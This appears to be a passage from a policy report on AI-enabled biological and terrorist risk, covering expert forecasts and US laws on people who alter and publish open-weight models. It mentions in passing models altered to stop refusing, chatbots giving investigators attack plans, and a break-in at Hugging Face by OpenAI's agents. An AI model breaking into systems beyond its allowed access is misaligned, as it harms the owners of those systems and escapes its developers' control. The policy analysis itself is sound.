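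Participants first estimated the 2028 risk without any conditions. They then estimated it again for each of 13 abilities, supposing that tests in early 2026 had shown AI to have that ability. One ability was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix experiments that have gone wrong.

| What the experts assumed | Median estimate for 2028 | Chance over ten years at that rate |
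|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches the best virology team | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards and DNA-order screening | 0.4% | 4% |

The last column uses the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. If the yearly risk is 1.5%, the chance of avoiding an epidemic for ten years is 0.985^10, or about 86%, which leaves a 14% chance of at least one. The experts gave estimates only for 2028, so this calculation assumes that the risk stays the same every year. That is doubtful because both AI and the defences against it are changing.

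The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% would mean at least 1,200 more deaths a year on average, since each epidemic in the question kills more than 100,000 people. The number could be far higher. The average epidemic would have to kill about 8 million people to reach the 100,000 extra deaths a year that the LessWrong author guessed for open models.

The protective measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk in the influenza scenario. But they included a legal requirement to keep frontier models closed, as well as better safeguards on those models and screening of DNA orders. The 0.4% therefore doesn't apply to a world where anyone can download a frontier model. The experts judged the measures together, so their answer doesn't show how much each one would help.

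Oddly, the experts saw slightly more danger in AI passing a written test than in AI enabling half of non-experts to make a virus. They may have thought that an AI as good as top virologists would also help skilled attackers. Or they may have been unable to make fine distinctions between unfamiliar scenarios, in which case a difference of a quarter of a percentage point means very little.

### The test that AI passed early

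The panel expected AI to gain most of the 13 abilities on the list between 2030 and 2040. Most participants expected it to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably gained a second ability on the list too, performing strongly on long questions about biological threats.

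o3 is a closed model, but open-weight models may well have reached the same level since, because DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly matches GPT-5, which is newer than o3, in general ability.

The experts' estimates do not establish that the yearly risk is now 1.5%. Someone who expects an ability in the 2030s and is asked to imagine it in 2026 may infer that AI as a whole is advancing much faster than they thought. Their new estimate then includes whatever else such rapid progress might bring by 2028, as well as the effect of the ability itself. The experts may also have assumed that an AI able to pass the test would be more useful in a laboratory than it turned out to be.

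The second panel's answers suggest that many forecasters did make that assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial with novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. The virologists' median prediction of 40% was the least accurate, while the superforecasters predicted 16%. These groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain.

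The same people put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, although o3 had by then matched the virologists. Their question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should, if anything, have raised the estimate. If they had shared the first panel's view of the virology test and known that AI had passed it, they should have answered closer to 1.5%. Three months later, 65 of them saw the trial's results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

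The two panels agreed more closely on the risk if AI did make laboratory skill common. The second panel put it at 1.3% if half the participants in a repeat of the trial completed the core tasks, and the first panel put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. In both cases the risk rises about fourfold. But the second panel expected this to take a long time, predicting that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 trial.

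Forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at written tests and overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Moving all their predicted dates earlier would correct the first error but make the second worse.

### How much the numbers are worth

A median can hide wide disagreement. In the second panel's first survey, a quarter of the estimates were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, a two-hundredfold difference. The mean can also be much higher than the median. If five forecasters gave 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median would be 0.3% but the mean would be about 1.3%. A government that weighted the five forecasts equally would plan for a risk about four times the median.

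Experience can't settle the disagreement quickly. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind is 97% if the yearly risk is 0.3% and 86% if it is 1.5%, so ten such years would only slightly favour the lower figure. It would take about 190 such years for the evidence to favour it by ten to one.

Researchers use these forecasts because they have little else. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on an earlier exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as probably the best available source on the risk of biological catastrophe. Its 170 participants, half of them superforecasters, debated 59 questions and revised their answers after hearing from one another. This is a sensible way to collect informed opinion, but the superforecasters had earned their reputation on near-term questions, which is limited evidence that they can judge rare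 disasters well. The second epidemic panel's estimates also moved closer together after its members saw each other's answers, but that agreement doesn't show the estimates are accurate.

Forecasters may also leave out events nobody has imagined. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) regards this as the main weakness of current analysis of catastrophic AI risk. It describes a "Lucretius problem", the habit of inferring future dangers only from past ones, and proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine scenarios. A list of scenarios based on earlier misuse would probably have left out the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

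In the second panel's survey, "human-caused" covered both laboratory accidents and deliberate releases, whether or not AI was involved. The 0.3% is therefore not an estimate of the risk from terrorists, or of the narrower risk from a small group using an AI model. It also can't be divided into separate figures for accidents and deliberate releases.

No sound survey from 2026 appears to ask experts or the public how likely a small actor is to cause a disaster, or how much an open-weight release would add to the risk. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 272 experts about AI risks in general. For AI with capabilities that could cause mass harm, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm at 21.5%. That category includes harm from malicious people, AI systems with harmful aims of their own, and technical failures, so the figure is not an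 estimate for small actors alone.

The experts compared a future in which governments and companies add no further protections against AI risks with one in which they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts. The researchers kept the description of these efforts short because a specific figure, such as a share of national income, might have biased the answers towards it. But experts who gave different answers may therefore have been imagining different protections.

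### Predictions about the first major attack

In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, Casper and his co-authors at Harvard's Belfer Center imagine that an attack has happened and work out which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have led to it. They did not ask a panel for probabilities, but they end with nine falsifiable predictions about cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

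Casper explained some of the group's expectations in a 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* The group counts a terrorist attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Its threshold for deaths is 2,000 times lower than in the epidemic forecasts, so a major attack could be likely even if a vast epidemic is not. A hack that killed nobody could qualify if it did enough damage, but the definition excludes careless releases because terrorism is deliberate.

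Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks a closed developer who uses every available protection can make a model very secure, though not perfectly so. He says a search of Hugging Face finds about 15,000 open-weight models that people have altered to stop them from refusing harmful requests.

An attack using an open-weight model or a badly protected closed model would confirm Casper's prediction, while one using stolen frontier weights or a closed model with strong safeguards would refute it. But if the attackers ran the model on their own machines, investigators might never learn which one it was. And an attack using a badly protected closed model would not be evidence that publishing weights had caused the harm.

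Casper expects the failure to lie in the developer's safeguards when the model is closed, since open-weight models have few reliable safeguards to fail. The prediction about closed models could become circular, because people may call any safeguards poor once an attacker has got past them. To test it fairly, someone would have to record, before any attack, how well each company protects its models.

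Even the best-known companies might do badly in such a record. *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got workable plans for terrorist attacks, including bombings and strikes on the power grid, from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Companies may still guard more closely against biological weapons than against conventional ones.

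Juelich, also one of the Belfer authors, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. They told her that the group had used leading AI models since 2023 to improve its weapons, tactics and secrecy. None of the uses she describes had yet led to the kind of mass-casualty attack that AI safety experts fear. Unlike a pair of teenagers, Boko Haram already had fighters, weapons and combat experience.

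If the first major attack comes from an organisation like this, it will suggest that AI helps already dangerous groups the most. A first attack by one or two people with no training or outside help would support the worry about small actors much more strongly. The Belfer predictions don't cover bombings or gun attacks planned with AI, however many people they kill.

Terrorism researchers mostly expect gradual change. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that extremists will use AI as it becomes part of ordinary software, and that propaganda and recruitment will be among the most important uses. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, argues that many of the feared attacks remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable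 and easy to adapt. That preference is a good reason to doubt that many of them will attempt a difficult biological attack, but a weaker reason to expect them to avoid AI, since a chatbot is cheap and easy to use.

Casper told the Harvard Gazette that "something's eventually going to happen", and that the risk is credible within months or a year or two, if it isn't already. A period without incidents could not disprove either statement. His forecast about hacking was more specific. Assuming open models lag by about six months, he thought one might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. Researchers can check this forecast with tests such as the British institute's simulated company network, on which Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in July.

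## What the law requires of an individual who releases a model

If Casper is right about the first major AI-enabled attack, the attackers may well use an open-weight model, possibly one that someone else has altered and published. American law requires very little of people who alter and publish models. State AI safety laws cover companies that train very large models themselves, and the general laws that cover individuals mostly apply after someone has done harm. Under one bill in Congress, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for altering large models, but it is unlikely to become law while Donald Trump is president.

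A law that sets its requirements by the amount of computing used treats careless and malicious developers alike if they use the same amount. Suppose two people in California spend $5,000 on rented chips to alter an open-weight model, then post the new weights on a public website. They may want a model that drafts better contracts, and not notice that their fine-tuning has weakened its safety training. Or they may train the model to help with anything, in the hope that a stranger will use it to hurt people.

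### A $5,000 project and the legal thresholds

If a rented chip costs $2 an hour, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours, or 9 million seconds. A chip that carries out 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second then gives the pair:

9 × 10^6 × 4 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP

California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, about 28,000 times as much. Reaching it at these prices would cost roughly $139 million. The lowest threshold in the bills described below is 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million.

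The pair do not need all of their $5,000, since the altered version of Llama 2 that Gopal and colleagues gave to their volunteers cost about $200 to make. If California divided its threshold by 10,000, the pair would still be under it.

Whether a law covers the pair therefore depends largely on whether it counts the original developer's computing as well as their own. If it counts both, it treats a weekend project based on a very large model as very large too. No realistic threshold will cover the pair if only their own computing counts.

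### What the states require

California's law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the text reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so an altered copy of a frontier model is arguably still a frontier model.

The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", a person who trained a frontier model, or began to, and who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power to do it. The pair used 3.6 × 10^21 operations, so they are not frontier developers on any natural reading. The law does not exempt individuals, so a very rich person who trained a frontier model alone would be covered.

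The same limit runs through the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer's work on a frontier model, or its release, will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Casper's group used the same figures to define a major attack. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

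- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaping the control of its developer or user.

If someone had done exactly this with help from the pair's model, the law would not have required the pair to foresee it, though it might have required the company that built the original model to do so. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment, and the risks of deployment include what other people do with the weights.

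The definition excludes information that anyone can already find in much the same form, which is a version of the marginal-risk test. But the information must be available from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse a release by pointing out that another company's model already gives the same dangerous advice. Otherwise, a series of models could each pass the test by adding only a little risk to the ones before.

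SB 53 puts further duties on "large" frontier developers, which JD Supra describes as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including their affiliates. JD Supra also cites a projection that about 30 models may exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. The law will therefore cover more of the models that people like the pair might start from, but it currently misses important ones. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold, although it scored higher than the original GPT-4. Many of the companies that publish the strongest weights are Chinese, and California would find it hard to enforce a penalty against them.

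New York and Illinois have passed related laws. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, defined a large developer as a person who had trained at least one frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training such models. The $100 million threshold is 20,000 times the pair's budget.

The New York draft would also have held a developer responsible for harm done by another person only if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". This is close to a legal test of uplift. Under it, two people who removed a model's safeguards might be responsible for an attack if the model had really helped the attacker, but would not be if the attacker could have done just as well with a search engine. However, the draft applied the test to large developers, and it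 was not the final text of the law.

Illinois' SB 315 is the only one of the three to require audits by an outside party, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Virginia has told its officials to study independent verification but does not yet require anything of developers.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI does not require anyone to submit a model. It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. MeriTalk reports that the order explicitly rules out using this arrangement as authority for mandatory licensing or advance approval. The pair don't need federal permission, and they don't have to tell anyone what they are doing.

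The order differs from the state laws in how it decides which models to cover. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency must create a classified process for measuring how well models can hack, and must set the level at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A measure of ability could include an altered model that cost $5,000 or one trained from scratch with unusually efficient methods, both of which FLOP thresholds miss.

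A secret test would be a poor basis for a compulsory rule on small developers, though. A large company can work with the agencies to learn its model's results, but the pair could not run the test themselves and would not know whether their model had crossed the threshold until an official contacted them.

According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the order also tells the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing law against people who break into computers, including those who use AI agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. This covers a person who uses an altered model in an attack, but not the person who published the model.

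### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has many AI bills before it, but by late November 2026 it had passed none of the safety bills below. Democrats won majorities in both houses that month. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It uses the 10^26 threshold and adds two higher tiers, based on revenue and on AI development spending over the previous three years. The duties in the table come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

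| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone covered by the 10^26 threshold | Publish a report on a model's abilities and risks when releasing it; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Submit to continuing review by a licensed independent organisation |

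The pair are clearly outside the upper two tiers. It is less certain that they are outside the lowest, because that tier has no minimum revenue and the wording is looser than California's. The bill covers an "entity" (a term it does not define) that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold, and it counts the original training run together with later modifications.

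The bill probably covers the pair only if they used 10^26 operations themselves. But someone could argue that the computing used to train the original model also counts toward an altered version, so that anyone who trains the original a little further has trained a frontier model. The pair would then have to publish a report on the model's risks before release, and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, since they based the bill on the size of the developer. Adopting California's phrase "the person has used" would remove the doubt.

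The bill also covers companies that open up a closed model. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This would be useful even though it doesn't bind the pair, because it applies to the release that gives them the model they start from.

The Secretary of Commerce could order a frontier developer to stop developing, releasing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require new findings. A developer that broke an order could be fined $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Trahan's office describes this power as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

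That exclusivity could leave a gap if the pair alter a model large enough to count as a frontier model and it turns out to be extremely dangerous. They are probably not frontier developers, so the Secretary could not send them an order, and no other official could restrict the model on the same grounds. Prosecutors could still use ordinary criminal law if the pair had broken it. The gap may not matter much in practice, because an order that arrived after publication could not recall the copies.

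The bill's approach to updating its thresholds is harder to defend. When officials review the computing threshold, they must consider better training methods and hardware, but they may only raise it. Better methods are a reason to lower it. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the slowest rate considered earlier, a model as good as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take about 3.3 × 10^25 next year and 1.1 × 10^25 the year after. Its developer would have no duties under the bill, although the model would be just as dangerous.

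Other approaches are more flexible. California's technology department must review SB 53's definitions every year and can recommend broadening or narrowing them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition but require Congress to approve it by joint resolution. Requiring approval would protect developers from a regulator who keeps extending their own powers, but it would make changes depend on a legislature that has moved slowly on AI.

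The FRONTIER Act may change considerably. On 1 December, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte. The July version would override state laws on frontier safety reporting and audits, including those of California, New York and Illinois, while the rewrite would override only state laws that are less strict.

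A separate part of the package from which the bill came would restrict the states more broadly. DLA Piper reports that it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model for three years, unless Congress renewed it, and would define development as what a developer does before releasing a model. This restriction would cover models of any size, while the federal duties start at 10^26 FLOP. A state might be unable to forbid people to strip the safeguards from a model, though it could still regulate how people used the result. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that this provision has drawn more opposition than any other in the package.

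### Other bills that aim at large developers

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the plan behind the bill covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either has more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. To block a model, the government would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

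These terms let the pair do as they like. They also weaken David Sacks's charge that Anthropic wants rules only it can easily follow, since a company trying to burden small competitors would not exempt them. The draft could still hurt rivals that are large enough to be covered but less prepared than Anthropic. It would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, which would suit Anthropic too.

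Senators from both parties have been negotiating another bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report in September that the bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes and let the government block unsafe releases. It was meant for models with the most advanced abilities, and the negotiators had published no text. An open-weight model might escape such a rule just by being six months behind the frontier, even if it could do more damage than any model that existed when the talks began.

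The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, might come closer to covering the pair. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have 30 days to test for serious abilities in hacking or in chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

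MeriTalk's account doesn't make clear whether a model modified by someone other than its developer would need a review, since the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules. The number of such models is a practical argument against requiring one. If even a tenth of the roughly 15,000 that Casper counted on Hugging Face needed a review, the NSA would have about 1,500 cases, many of them near-copies of one another, and any model it didn't review by the deadline would be let through. The agency would do better to examine the few dozen original models and assess what a person could turn them into.

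### A ban that would reach the two people

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had staff and rules in place. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September, and it is in committee in both houses.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, a figure the department's head would adjust each year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system. Whether the pair could fine-tune a model would therefore depend on the compute used to train the original. They would break the law by fine-tuning a model that had taken 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as GPT-4, even though their fine-tuning accounted for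 less than one five-thousandth of the total compute. The pause would not stop them from fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3, which took roughly a third of the threshold.

Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, applies the penalties to any "person or entity" and compares them with the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so the careless pair might avoid prison if they had no idea that the rules covered a contract-drafting model, but they would still have to stop.

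The pause covers harmless alterations as well as dangerous ones. It would stop a hospital from adapting a large model to its own records and safety researchers from fine-tuning one to study its weaknesses. The pause would end only when the department had enough staff and had written its rules. Supporters could therefore call it temporary, but the bill sets no deadline, at least in the published accounts.

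The definition of superintelligence could also cover smaller projects. The sponsors' summary includes any system that "can easily be modified" to match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, a developer could break the law by publishing a model that was within the limits if two people could modify it to exceed them. Later accounts of the bill define superintelligence somewhat differently, so the phrase may be dropped.

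When the bill appeared, the *Los Angeles Times*' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The election has made passage slightly more likely. One Democratic representative has called for a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda from the first day, but Trump would have to sign the bill, and he has resisted much milder rules.

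Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several other ideas that bear on individuals, including Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act, which would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. Of all the proposals, this is the best aimed at the malicious pair, because it covers what they set out to do, whatever the size of their group. It would not cover the careless pair, who never meant to bypass anything. The main uncertainty is whether a set of altered weights counts as "software meant to bypass" controls or simply as a model without them. A broad reading might also threaten researchers who build such tools to test a model's defences.

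Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees of AI companies who disable technical safeguards. As described, it would not cover two people working at home on their own, because they are not employees of an AI company. Representative Ted Lieu wants developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, from Lieu's office, links this proposal to the break-in by OpenAI's agents. In that case, the company was able to stop the agents and did. Developers who publish a model's weights can't keep that ability, so applying the requirement to them would amount to a ban on publishing weights.

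| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Would it bind the two people? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Passed | No, they used too little computing |
| Executive order of 2 June | In force | No, it is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | In committee, under revision | Probably not, though the wording is loose |
| Anthropic's draft | Not introduced | No |
| American AI Security Act | In committee | Depends on the detailed rules |
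| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | In committee | Yes, if the original model took at least 10^25 FLOP |
| SAFE AI Act | Proposed | Possibly, if they meant to remove safeguards |

### Why export controls don't work on published weights

Governments already control the export of dangerous technology, and the United States has applied this power to AI models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a directive of 12 June 2026 in which the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality at login, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide.

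The directive was crude, but it took effect because Anthropic could shut off access to the model. If the company had already published the weights, everyone with a copy could have kept using the model. An order to the pair after publication would fail for the same reason.

A rule that required a licence for foreign access before publication would also forbid two people to publish weights at all, which goes much further than the phrase "export control" suggests. Anyone in the world can download from a public website, and two people can't check the nationality of anonymous downloaders when Anthropic couldn't do it for its own customers.

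Export controls also don't suit this case, because they keep American technology from foreigners, and the pair are likely to start by importing a Chinese model. Another Gottheimer bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private citizens could still download and alter the models.

Khawam thinks controls can still help if they apply at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are the obvious candidate, since someone has to train a strong model before anyone can alter it. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress want to use the annual defence bill to restrict sales to China further. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips and remote access to them. In November the Commerce Department also acted against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips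 in other countries.

Tighter chip controls would not hinder the pair, who rent an ordinary amount of computing at home. In a few years, the controls might leave them with weaker models to start from, but that depends on governments keeping to the policy, and American policy has not been steady. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 American chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then.

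### Laws that apply once someone is hurt

The general law on breaking into computers already covers individuals, and carelessness is not a complete defence. A court convicted Robert Tappan Morris over his worm although he had not meant to disrupt anyone's work. His case suggests that the pair might also be convicted if they gave their model control of other programs and let it run on the internet, and it broke into a hospital's network. But Morris had written his program to enter other people's machines. Someone whose contract-drafting agent unexpectedly broke into a network would have a better argument that they never intended any unauthorised access.

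Paras Jha published the Mirai code, and somebody else used a version of it to attack Dyn. Prosecutors did not accuse Jha of that attack. This suggests how hard it can be to hold a publisher responsible for a stranger's crime, though a decision not to bring a charge is not a ruling on what the law allows. The malicious pair might be in much the same position if they only posted their model and waited.

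Proposed rules on sexual images have a similar gap. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill, passed by the Senate in January 2026, that would let victims of sexually explicit fakes sue individuals who knowingly produce or distribute them. The bill has no computing or revenue threshold, so it would cover a teenager who makes a fake of a classmate. As the tracker describes it, the bill would not cover someone who altered the image generator and put it online for thousands of people to use, unless that person also produced or distributed the fakes.

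Other bills would make it easier for victims of hacking to claim damages. Crowell & Moring mention proposals from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, and from Trahan, that would let victims sue the operators and developers of AI agents. These could apply to a small developer, but a victim would first have to find out which model the attacker used and who altered it. Investigators may never learn either if the attacker ran the model on a private machine.

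Even a victim who won a lawsuit would recover little from two people with modest savings. If they had $50,000 and an attack did $10 million of damage, they could pay 0.5% of it. A large company has far more to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a stronger reason to take care. Liability would mainly help by warning the careless pair to test the model before posting it, while the malicious pair would post it anonymously.

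The FRONTIER Act would not change these general laws or state rules on how people use AI. Someone who hacked a bank with an altered model would face the same charges as before. But the general laws require almost nothing of a person before they publish a model's weights, which is the only time a mistake can be corrected.

### Whom a safety law should cover

Cost is a strong argument for high thresholds. Thousands of people alter open-weight models, and the great majority do no harm. Suppose that 10,000 people publish altered models in a year, that ten of the models are dangerous, and that the law requires every publisher to pay for a $2,000 safety test. The tests would cost about $20 million. If five of the dangerous models come from malicious publishers who ignore the law, the tests can find at most the other five, at about $4 million each.

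The tests would save more than they cost if more than one in every 250 such models went on to cause $1 billion of damage. But the example assumes that a reliable test exists for $2,000, and no such test exists for biological weapons. The laboratory trial with novices cost $1.9 million. A student who had to meet a large developer's standard would not publish, and neither would most of the outside researchers who find faults in models. Hobbyists could also move their work to a website in another country.

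For some risks, large companies are also the right ones to regulate. They have the strongest models, and the accidents of July 2026 happened on their machines. Auditors can examine a company's training records, question its staff and return the following year. The FRONTIER Act directs officials to set its thresholds so that they cover those whose activities present catastrophic risk and no one else.

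Once weights are public, the size of a developer is a poor guide to the danger of a release. The pair used two thousand five hundred hours of computing, but they built on a model that someone else had spent hundreds of millions of dollars developing. In the terms of the unilateralist's curse, these laws lower p, the chance of a mistake, for a handful of companies. They do not lower it for the thousands of people who can each publish their own version, and who make up most of N, the number of actors.

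Lowering the threshold would close this gap only if it went so low that it covered nearly every hobbyist. It would be better to regulate the first release and require the developer to test what others could turn the model into. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it fine-tuned for harmful purposes before publishing it. Regulators would then have to oversee about 30 very large models in 2027, or 200 in 2030, according to a projection that JD Supra cites, whereas a rule on modifications would require them to oversee many thousands. What two people do with the original model also matters much less if it has no dangerous ability for fine-tuning to bring out.

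For that to work, the law has to cover the models that people actually alter. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP leaves out DeepSeek-V3 and may leave out more capable successors as training becomes more efficient. A test of ability would track how dangerous a model is better than a compute threshold does, provided that small developers had an inexpensive way to learn in advance whether their model needed testing. An American legal duty has little effect on a model first published in China unless its developer wants American customers. The Wire China reports that President Xi warned about AI's advance in the same July speech in which he encouraged open-source development, so the Chinese government may come to want such tests as well. A narrow ban on deliberately removing safeguards, like the one Warner proposed, could then be used against the malicious pair if the police could find them.

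## Access controls held by developers, hosts and suppliers

The two people with $5,000 can ignore most of the law, but they still depend on companies. They need a model trained by somebody else, a website where they can download it and publish their own version, and probably some rented chips. Anyone who later wanted to make a virus with the model's help would also have to buy laboratory supplies. Each of these companies can refuse a customer, sometimes before the customer has broken any law.

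### Guarding the weights

A developer can keep a model closed only if nobody steals its weights. Developers can limit how many employees have access to the weights, record who opens them and restrict how fast data leaves the network. A speed limit is more useful when the file is large. A model as large as Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when heavily compressed. An intruder sending out 100 megabits a second would need 31 hours to copy it. At 1 megabit a second, the copy would take about 130 days, which gives the company far longer to notice. A speed limit does not stop an employee who has permission to move the file.

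This control affects only the spread of leaked or stolen weights. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it works, because a company may not notice a theft or may not disclose it. The absence of any confirmed theft up to December 2025 is therefore only mildly reassuring. The control also doesn't protect weights once they leave the developer's own network. Meta's LLaMA weights leaked after the company sent them to researchers.

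American export rules used to cover the weights of very advanced models too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department dropped this control in November, as part of a rule that mainly concerns rented chips. The weights are probably about as safe as before, because the government had never enforced the control and a licence requirement would not have stopped a thief.

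### Vetting the people who use risky abilities

Developers can also sell a model to everyone while keeping its most dangerous abilities for people they have checked. A system card from Anthropic (2026) describes one model in two forms. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic also limits the next version to vetted organisations, and security teams can apply to use its advanced hacking abilities.

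OpenAI sorts approved users of its Daybreak programme into levels. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. Several models refuse less often for Blue users, but GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards. Daybreak Red covers work such as penetration testing. Red users go through stricter identity checks and get a version of Astra that refuses less often. They need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in security.

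Vetted access can restrict who builds an agent on a closed model, but not who downloads an open-weight model. It therefore protects people only until open-weight models catch up, which has recently taken four to seven months for hacking ability.

The two companies at first differed on how many people to let in. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, while OpenAI was trying to make its tools more widely available for defence. OpenAI had started automatic identity checks for individuals in February, and in April it added higher levels of access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* invites both individuals and organisations to apply, but approval is not automatic. OpenAI considers, among other things, what applicants intend to do and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly.

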